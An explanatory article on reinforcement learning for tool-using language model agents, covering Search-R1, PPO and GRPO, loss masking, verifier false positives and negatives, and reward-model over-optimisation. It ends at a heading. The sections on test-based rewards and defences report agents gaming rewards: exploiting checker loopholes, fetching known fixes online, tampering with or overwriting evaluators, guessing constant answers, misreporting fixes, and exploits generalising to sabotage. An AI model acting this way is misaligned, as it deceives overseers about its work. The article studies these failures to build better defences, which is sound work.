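# Outcome-only rewards, masking of tool outputs and tool-call limits in reinforcement learning for language model agents

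## How a tool-using language model is trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one and adds it to the text before the next step. A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code or a computer's command line. Reinforcement learning is one way to teach the model to use them. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its probabilities) so that text like that of the better attempts becomes more likely. Much of the method's appeal is that people don't have to write demonstrations for the model to copy, such as good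 sequences of searches, which are hard to collect in quantity.

Early work of this sort mostly dealt with tasks that need no tools, such as mathematics problems, where the model writes one response and is scored on it. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses the term "agentic RL" for newer training in which the model makes a series of decisions and its environment responds to them.

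### One attempt, from question to answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025), a method for teaching a model to answer factual questions with a search engine, is a simple example of the procedure. It prompts the model to put its reasoning, any search query and its final answer in separate pairs of tags. The model generates text token by token. When it closes a query tag, the software pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the top three passages into the text, inside their own tags. The model then continues writing with the passages in its context. This loop repeats until the model gives an answer or runs out of permitted actions. If the model stops without writing a query or an answer, the software inserts a note that the action was incorrect and needs a rethink, and the model tries again.

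One question in a paper by Jin and colleagues asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume named Curious. A model trained with a search engine searched for the perfume and got a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and got McComb, Mississippi. It searched a third time, for McComb itself, before giving the right answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the last search as the model checking its conclusion, but just before that search, the model wrote that it needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" was, which looks more like confusion. A model trained on the same data without a search engine wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

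A rollout is the full record of the model's text, its queries and the returned passages, in order. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token. An observation is text returned by a tool; it appears in the same string as the model's own text, but the model did not generate it. The rollout ends with a reward, a number that training is meant to increase. Search-R1 gives a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it is given once, for the final result. The procedure that computes it, here a string comparison, is called a verifier.

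Searching an encyclopedia doesn't change it, but some tools do change their environment. Wolfe notes in *Agentic RL* that, in general, the state of the task includes more than the text in front of the model. An agent with a command line can edit or delete a file, and the change persists whether or not the model later looks at it. Tools may also return different results at different times. The policy therefore acts on a history of observations without seeing the full state, and the setting is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which the agent writes "go south" and reads that it is now in front of a garden, without seeing the map. In that formulation, any reward for a turn is assigned to the token that ends the turn, because the environment acts only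 on a complete command, and every other token in the turn has a reward of zero.

### Turning a score into an update

Suppose the answer was right and the reward is 1. The optimiser has to convert that single number into a change in billions of parameters, and the policy gradient is the standard means of doing so. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, gives a rule that takes the following form when the advantage serves as the weight:

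$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $a_t$ is the token it wrote at step $t$, $s_t$ is everything in its context at that step, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gave that token. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely in the same context. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than a baseline. The update makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the magnitude of $A_t$ scales the update.

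The baseline matters because raw rewards are noisy. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, only successes update the model. Subtracting an average reward makes failures update it too. As long as the baseline does not depend on the token being evaluated, subtracting it reduces the variance of the update without changing its expected direction.

In Lambert's derivation of the rule, the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities the policy gave to its own tokens and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ then leaves only the terms for tokens the model wrote, because the behaviour of an environment such as a search engine does not depend on the model's parameters.

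### PPO and GRPO

Rollouts are expensive to generate, so developers like to take several optimisation steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the batch, and repeated steps on stale data can wreck it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) deals with this by capping how much any step can gain. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and maximise the average of

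$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio within the stated range and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token to which the old policy gave a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.36 and is flat after that, so nothing pushes it further. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.24. The minimum in the formula makes the cap one-sided. When an update has moved a token the wrong way, for instance by making a good token rarer, the unclipped term applies and the gradient pulls it back at full strength.

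The original evidence for clipping comes from networks of two small layers trained on seven simulated robotics tasks, a setting very different from language models. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39, and training with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82.

PPO computes advantages using a second network, the value network, which predicts at each token how much reward the rollout will earn. With the settings in Search-R1, and ignoring a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. Suppose the prediction is 0.4 before a search and 0.9 once the passage with the birthplace is in view. If the rollout succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.6 before the search and 0.1 after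 it, so the query gets most of the credit. Poor predictions lead to poor credit assignment, however, and the value network usually has about as many parameters as the policy, so training and storing it takes a lot of compute and memory.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model of 7 billion parameters, does without the value network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same task and lets them serve as each other's baseline. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$,

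$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token that the model wrote in that rollout receives the same $A_i$. The clipping is the same as in PPO.

In an invented example, the policy attempts the perfume question four times. In the first rollout, it searches twice, once for the perfume and once for the singer's birthplace, and answers correctly. It writes 120 tokens, and the search engine returns 600 tokens. The second rollout is also correct, and the third and fourth are wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

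All 120 of the model's tokens in the first rollout get +1, including both the well-chosen query and the idle phrase. All of the model's tokens in the third get −1, even if its opening search was sensible and the mistake came later. If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the question would have contributed no reward signal in that round.

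Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. It gives more weight to questions on which nearly all attempts had the same result. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, a lone correct rollout has an advantage of about 7.9, whereas each correct rollout in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Without the division, the figures are 0.98 and 0.5, so the lone success has about twice the weight of a success in the even group instead of about eight times. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division in 2025 because they considered it a source of bias. Lambert also notes a drawback of dropping it, which is that the model may learn most from questions it almost always fails.

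The choice between the two algorithms is also unsettled for agents. Wolfe describes GRPO as the more common, but the developers of the language model GLM-5.2 went back to PPO for long tasks. Their software summarises a long rollout as it proceeds, which splits it into several pieces for training. Different attempts at the same task then produce different numbers of pieces with very different lengths, which makes comparison within a group awkward.

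### Three decisions that tools bring with them

Designers must decide what to reward. This question arose before models used tools, and *DeepSeekMath* had already tried scoring each step of a written solution as well as its end. With tool calls, a program can check whether the search returned a relevant document, whether the code ran, and whether the call had the right syntax, all without understanding the reasoning. The designer can give extra reward for any of these, but each one adds a way for the model to earn reward without answering the question. If the designer rewards none of them, the final score is the only reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit, describes the resulting problem as having two levels, which are finding the turn that made the difference and then finding the tokens within that turn that did.

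Developers must also decide which tokens to train on. When a model answers from its own knowledge, it writes everything after the prompt. In the first rollout above, however, 600 of the 720 tokens came from the search engine. Training software handles the rollout as one string, and by default it applies the advantage of +1 to an encyclopedia's sentences about perfume as well as to the model's own text. Jin and colleagues prevent this with a loss mask, a 0 or 1 for each token that marks whether it counts in the loss (the quantity that the optimiser reduces). In their own trial, training without the mask gave lower scores. The model can still read masked text in its context, so loss masking differs from deleting old observations to free up space, although people call both "observation masking".

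A cap on length is enough for a single response, but with tool use, training also has to control the number of calls. Each call stops generation while another system does its work, and it adds text to a context of limited size. If every correct answer receives a reward of 1, the reward is the same whether the model searches twice or twenty times. A designer can set a fixed limit, as Search-R1 does at four actions per rollout, or subtract from the reward for each call.

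### What Search-R1 achieved

Search-R1 uses an outcome-only reward, masks tool outputs and sets a fixed limit on tool calls. Jin and colleagues applied it to base and instruct versions of the open Qwen2.5 models. Base versions have had only the initial training on large amounts of text, while instruct versions have been further trained to follow instructions. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the search engine ran over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training took 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They then tested the models on seven question sets, five of which were not used in training.

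After training with search, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 exact match, meaning it gave the reference answer about 43% of the time. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which searches once using the question itself and adds the results to the prompt, averaged 0.304. Reinforcement learning on the same questions without search averaged 0.276. The trained search model scored higher than both on all seven sets. The averages at other sizes, with Search-R1 trained using PPO, were as follows.

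| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning without search (base) | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1 (base) | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1 (instruct) | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

The smallest model gains the least from Search-R1 training, and its gains are uneven. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 0.088 after Search-R1 training and 0.224 after training without search.

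Jin and colleagues compared their model with an untrained baseline that was given retrieved passages and a trained baseline that had none, but they did not report a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer from passages fetched once, in advance. The result therefore supports combining search with training, but it does not separate the benefit of learning to write queries from the benefit of having passages during training.

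The 0.431 figure comes from training with PPO. The same base model trained with GRPO averaged 0.350. Jin and colleagues call the two algorithms comparable in final performance. That is fair for the other three models they tried at 3 and 7 billion parameters, where GRPO scored about 0.01 higher, but it is hard to reconcile with the result for this model. They found that GRPO learned faster but that its reward could collapse late in training.

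This work dates from 2025 and used models that are now small and old, so the 0.431 figure doesn't show how well a current system would do. Later work still uses the training recipe. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the loop, the mask and GRPO, add a reward for correct format, and put worked examples in the prompt that they gradually remove. They report an average of 49.1% on five question sets for the 7-billion-parameter instruct model, against 38.2% for Search-R1. But their model searched live Google results, while the scores they list for Search-R1 are identical to those Jin and colleagues obtained with the 2018 Wikipedia. An unknown part of the eleven-point gap may therefore be due to the better search engine.

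## Rewards from final answers and test results

A verifier scores a finished rollout using only the text inside the answer tags, or the files on the agent's machine when the agent stops. The optimiser gets no other information about success, so when the verifier scores a rollout wrongly, the model trains on the wrong reward.

### Short answers

With $a$ for the model's answer and $g$ for the reference answer, the exact-match rule that Jin and colleagues use is

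$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{norm}(a)=\mathrm{norm}(g)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where "norm" usually means putting the text in lower case and dropping punctuation and articles. The rule is cheap but strict. If the reference for the perfume question is "McComb, Mississippi", then "McComb" earns 0, which is also what "Houston" earns. Dataset builders can list several acceptable answers, though they won't think of them all. The rule also rewards luck. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip earns 1 half the time.

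Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If $c$ is the number of shared words and $|a|$ and $|g|$ are the lengths, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{|a|+|g|}$$

With F1, "McComb" now earns 0.67, but "Jackson, Mississippi", a different town, earns 0.5. If the other three rollouts in a group of four score 0, GRPO gives this wrong answer a positive advantage and makes it more likely. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small training runs, groups F1 with exact match and unit tests as judgements that a program can make.

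### Mathematical answers

In mathematics the same value has many spellings, so developers replace the string comparison with an equivalence check. The checker extracts the final answer, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the reference by string rules, by computer algebra or numerically. A numerical check typically gives a reward of 1 when

$$|a-g| \le \tau\,|g|$$

for some small tolerance $\tau$. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, use 1/2 and 0.5 as their example of equal answers that a string comparison treats as different.

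How well final-answer rewards work depends heavily on the checker. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote answers in ways that provably preserve their meaning and ran four widely used checkers on them. The most lenient accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the strictest accepted 53.8%. Xin also found that one checker accepted wrong answers because its tolerance grew with the size of the reference answer. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted every one from 10,000 up, so a model that answered 20,001 instead of 20,000 would get full marks.

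Models adapt to quirks in the checkers that score their answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

### Tests for code and terminal tasks

Many different programs can fix the same bug, so a comparison with a reference text is useless here. The training software instead runs a fixed set of tests in the agent's container, an isolated environment that holds the task's files and programs. It does this after the agent has stopped. For $m$ tests,

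$$r = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{test } j \text{ passes on the final state}]$$

which is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. A patch that passes nineteen tests out of twenty earns nothing.

Rewards based on test results can be wrong when the tests are faulty. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found tasks whose tests required a spelling mistake from the original code, so a correct patch with correct spelling would fail. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found two tasks with the opposite fault. The original developers had bundled unrelated work into the same change, and the tests covered only that work, so a patch that ignored the reported bug earned a reward of 1.

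### Two test-based set-ups

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) train agents to work at a command line. Their 8,870 tasks cover data processing, system operations and software tools. Of these, 2,700 came from two existing collections and 6,170 from a pipeline that generates task descriptions and containers. They kept only tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once in 16 attempts, held out 100 for validation and trained on the rest.

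At each turn, the model writes some reasoning followed by a command, or signals that it has finished. The software runs the command and returns the output, any error messages and the exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. An episode can last up to 16 turns and ten minutes, with a context of 16,000 tokens and at most 2,048 new tokens per turn. When the episode ends, the software runs unit tests with a two-minute limit. Each test is a small program that checks one expected behaviour. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

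Shrivastava and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per task. They did the same with a version of the smaller model that had already learned from about 15,000 demonstrations. The 8-billion-parameter model often solved a task in fewer than 15% of its rollouts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 will contain no success and so provide no reward signal. Plain GRPO still raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the 100 held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%.

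The GPT-5 filter removes tasks that nobody could pass, but it doesn't screen out tests that are too easy. A task with careless tests is more likely to remain after filtering than one with strict tests.

The Qwen Team's recipe for software engineering includes a check of that kind. Its tasks come from pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) that are linked to reported issues. A pipeline separates each accepted change into the fix and its tests, restores the repository to its earlier state, and builds a container with a script that returns pass or fail. The script must fail on the old code with the new tests added, and pass once the fix is applied. If it fails either requirement, another agent repairs it.

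Tests may still check something that the written task never mentions. The Qwen Team therefore had a language model explore each repository, read the tests and decide whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Compared with human labels, versions of this filter reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.95 on whether the instructions were clear, but only 0.75 to 0.81 on whether the tests matched them. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks improved an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on two software benchmarks and left its score on a third about the same.

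### What an error does to training

A false negative is correct work that earns 0, and a false positive is wrong work that earns 1. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a rate for each. The false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct work that the verifier rejects, and the false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong work that it accepts. If errors depend on nothing except whether the work is correct, then correct work earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and wrong work earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

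$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only $J$, the checker's acceptance rate for correct work minus its acceptance rate for wrong work, affects the direction of learning. A checker that rejects 30% of correct work and accepts 10% of wrong work has a $J$ of 0.6, so the learning signal is 60% as strong as it would be with a perfect checker, before any division by the standard deviation. When $J$ is 0 there is no signal, and when it is negative, training favours wrong work.

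In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this model to correct the reward. If both error rates are known, subtracting $\rho^+$ from the observed reward and dividing by $J$ gives a reward that is correct on average. This correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. A second version needs only the false-negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second checker.

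Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% with clean rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed.

Verifier errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier for some arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted responses that contained a particular word. The model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time. An average error rate measured before training doesn't distinguish these cases, because a loophole that the model rarely triggers at first can later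 appear in most of its responses.

### Correct work that fails

The best-known audit of false negatives covers part of an evaluation set, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 software issues. Rajan reports that in February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 hard problems from the set and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because models often failed these problems and one would expect to find broken tests among them. The flawed problems OpenAI found make up about a sixth of the benchmark.

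The Qwen Team found a similar pattern in training tasks. When it sorted one collection by how often a model solved each task, unclear or badly tested tasks made up a much larger share of those the model never solved. A developer who assumes that unsolved tasks are merely difficult, and gives them more attempts, will spend much of the extra computing time on tasks where good work cannot earn a reward.

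Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in mathematics, of which 38.5% were correct, mostly rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Repairing the false negatives raised the final benchmark score only from 51.82 to 54.46. Error rates can be low in a narrow domain. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used a separate checking program, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, for each of many algebra theorems. One author judged 177 model outputs by hand and disagreed with 2 of the 76 rejections and 2 of the 101 acceptances.

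Infrastructure failures can also cause false negatives. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token, in 147 task environments. They audited the rollouts every one to three days and merged 305 fixes. In 49 environments, server stalls, memory limits and similar failures ended sessions early. The software can retry or drop a lost session, but if the environment returns a grade of 0, it counts as a real failure in training. These zeros aren't random. For example, if programs that need a lot of memory crash the grader, training will discourage them even when they are correct.

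### Wrong work that passes

Rajan looked for false positives in rollouts that had already passed their tests and entered public training sets. For each rollout, a language model wrote a small program that called the changed code on several inputs and compared the results with those of the reference fix. Models then reviewed the differences that concerned behaviour described in the task.

| Training set | Passing rollouts checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
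|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, and the first figure is 10.5% under a more lenient count. The samples and review procedures also differ, so the table is not a ranking. Many of the wrong fixes were incomplete, and others contained special cases for the exact inputs that the tests used.

Weak tests of this kind may do little damage on their own. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that trained models on short Python problems with either the original tests or better ones. The analysis was fixed in advance. Both groups improved, and the amount of wrong code that the weaker tests rewarded stayed flat during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed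 by 0.20 between the groups.

Agents with a command line have more ways to cheat on tests than a model that writes one short function. They may find the official fix or alter the tests. The Qwen Team compared two training runs of Qwen-Turbo, one with a monitor that checked each rollout's commands, file edits and network access and penalised suspicious patterns. On three software benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed 68.8% of attempts on average, but 28.6 of those percentage points came from attempts that triggered the monitor, leaving a clean pass rate of 40.2%. The model trained with the monitor had a lower total pass rate, 61.1%, but a higher clean pass rate, 60.5%, so choosing by total pass rate alone would have favoured the worse model.

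This evidence is limited because the same monitor penalises shortcuts in training and counts them afterwards, so any shortcut it misses is counted as clean work. The Qwen Team reduced this problem by reviewing new rollouts and updating its list of patterns. This comparison, from June 2026, is a training study of verification for agents, a kind of study that Gupta and Joshi state does not yet exist.

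Results can be much worse when a policy can overwrite the program that scores it. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with Phi-4-mini, a small model, in which 99.9% of rollouts ended up exploiting the evaluator and only 1.2% of first attempts solved the coding problem. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that exploits learned in production coding environments generalised to other misbehaviour, including sabotage.

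Guessing is a less obvious way to pass tests. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, a program that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score because most test cases expected an error, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on exactly that score. A model can also rely on memory instead of evidence. In a cricket-betting task built from past matches, the model's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with the 57.5% implied by a well-calibrated market. This is consistent with the model having read the results during its initial training.

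### Which defences work

Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers on a server outside the container and copy hidden tests in only when the agent submits its work. This separation is necessary but easy to break by accident. In 60 of their environments, some part of the reference reached the model, most often through feedback text. One environment listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission. The team now limits feedback to correctness, scores and counts.

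Isolating the grader is harder, because grading requires running the agent's code. Zarov and colleagues grade in the container and, from outside it, compare its tools and graded files with a record made before the agent started. They decided against running the code on the server that holds the answers, since that would put untrusted code next to the answers.

Blocking one way of getting a known fix often led agents to use another. After researchers removed the later history from the repositories in one collection, 24 of 66 audited sessions fetched the fix over the internet instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Cutting off internet access entirely would have broken tasks that need to install software, so they wrote rules that allow some addresses and block others.

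Zarov and colleagues changed the scoring to discourage constant answers. For tasks that ask whether inputs are valid, the score is the share of valid inputs that the program accepts minus the share of invalid inputs that it accepts. This is the same $J$ as above, applied to the agent's program rather than to the verifier. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0 on average.

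Extra tests can catch wrong patches that would otherwise pass (false positives), but faulty ones can reject correct patches (false negatives). When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that could be decided failed on the reference fix. Rajan therefore runs each new test on both patches and keeps it only if the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

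Most of this evidence is counts of exploits before and after a repair. The Qwen Team's two runs are stronger evidence about training because they show what happened to the model. However, they test a monitor added to an environment the team had already hardened.

### What a pass implies about the steps

A reward of 1 is evidence that the final answer or state passed the check, but for a single rollout it is weak evidence about the steps before it. The model that answered the perfume question earned its reward despite an unnecessary third search, and it could have earned the same reward by ignoring the passages and answering from memory.

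Outcomes become more informative about individual steps when averaged over many rollouts. If a step raises the chance of passing from 40% to 60%, rollouts that include it receive higher rewards on average, and the policy gradient makes the step more likely. But this also reinforces steps that the designer would forbid, if they help to pass the tests. In the Qwen Team's training data, 60.0% of all rollouts passed, compared with 41.5% of those that tampered with the evaluation software and 72.3% of those that retrieved an existing solution. These are correlations, and agents may tamper mainly on tasks that are already going badly. Still, they suggest that a reward based only on the tests would encourage retrieval, because the tests check the finished code and not where it came from.

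Gupta and Joshi note that whether a lucky guess counts as a false positive depends partly on what the designer wants to reward. The guess is a true positive if the goal is only a correct answer, but a false positive if the goal also includes sound reasoning or permitted methods. Improving a check of the final state cannot remove that kind of false positive.

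## Why learned reward models are avoided, and where model judges are used

String comparisons and test suites can only score work that someone has managed to reduce to a string or a test. A neural reward model is more flexible. It is a network, usually a language model with an extra output for a single number, that learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. If it gives the responses scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is

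$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded judgements, and the policy is then trained to raise the score. A good reward model would give "McComb" most of the credit it loses under exact match, and it could also score an essay, which has no reference answer.

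### The objection in DeepSeek-R1 and Search-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of about 660 billion parameters, explains why the company DeepSeek scored mathematics, code and logic by rules alone. DeepSeek had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training pipeline. Jin and colleagues follow this reasoning for Search-R1 and add that language models are sensitive to the form of the reward. They did not report a version trained with a neural reward model for comparison.

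DeepSeek did use neural reward models for general requests, where it had no rule to apply. It trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times in randomised order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. The policy still learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and its reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

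This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one plot. The helpfulness model was also not meant to score programming, so some of the fall on Codeforces may have come from training for something else. Experiments are more informative when they track the quality the reward model was meant to measure.

### How over-optimisation happens

Suppose a reward model is trained on comparisons between outputs of the starting policy. It usually scores similar outputs correctly, but it overrates some, perhaps for a confident tone. The optimiser makes the highest-scoring outputs more likely, so overrated outputs become more common along with good ones. After enough updates, the policy writes text of a kind that hardly appeared in the comparisons, and the score becomes a poor guide to quality. Real improvements are then much harder to find than overrated outputs, and quality starts to fall.

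Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is trained against a learned reward model. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this model and used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to raise a proxy's score. The proxy's score kept rising during training, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

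They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which is 0 when the two give identical probabilities and grows as they separate. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, the gold reward in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ governs how quickly it erodes. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the formula returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in line with training time. If the fitted curve held that far, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose everything it had gained.

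Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$ but almost the same $\alpha$, so their main benefit was a later and higher peak in gold reward. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one. A penalty on divergence acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

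Random error can't explain why quality eventually falls. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, then on average half of any gain in score is real, so quality still rises with the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm because it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. Quality falls only if the errors favour the outputs that training moves towards. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise and then fall, but can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

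### Later measurements

Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula above also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the gold reward.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows as

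$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation has no more information to draw on. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling what 1,000 comparisons achieve would take a trillion.

The measured peaks fitted this shape well. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that fit alone doesn't settle the form. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured the square root. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy instead of training one. They also collected all their comparisons in advance, so the law doesn't cover a reward model that developers keep retraining on the policy's latest outputs.

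Retraining of that kind is the obvious remedy, but DeepSeek considered it too expensive. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Tool text and long rollouts

None of these experiments trained agents, which are probably harder to score. If a reward model is trained on ordinary replies, its training data includes few transcripts full of search results, error messages and file listings. Such text made up most of the tokens in the invented perfume rollout. The policy also chooses its queries, which gives it some control over the outside text in the reward model's input, and it could learn to fetch passages that raise the score.

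The length of transcripts is another difficulty. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, while the policy could write up to 32,768 in the preceding stage of training. DeepSeek scored only the final summary for helpfulness. An agent's developer could do the same, but then the reward model would have no search results to check the summary's claims against. Even the full transcript may omit what matters, since an agent can report that it fixed a file when a test run in the container would show that the file is still broken.

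*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures how often model judges, which are language models prompted to grade an attempt, pass attempts that failed. It argues that a judge with a generic prompt tends to reward fluent writing. To correct this, it derives the judge's instructions from attempts with known outcomes. The paper studies evaluation, so it doesn't show how quickly a policy in training would learn to exploit such a judge.

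### A case where the judge beat the rule

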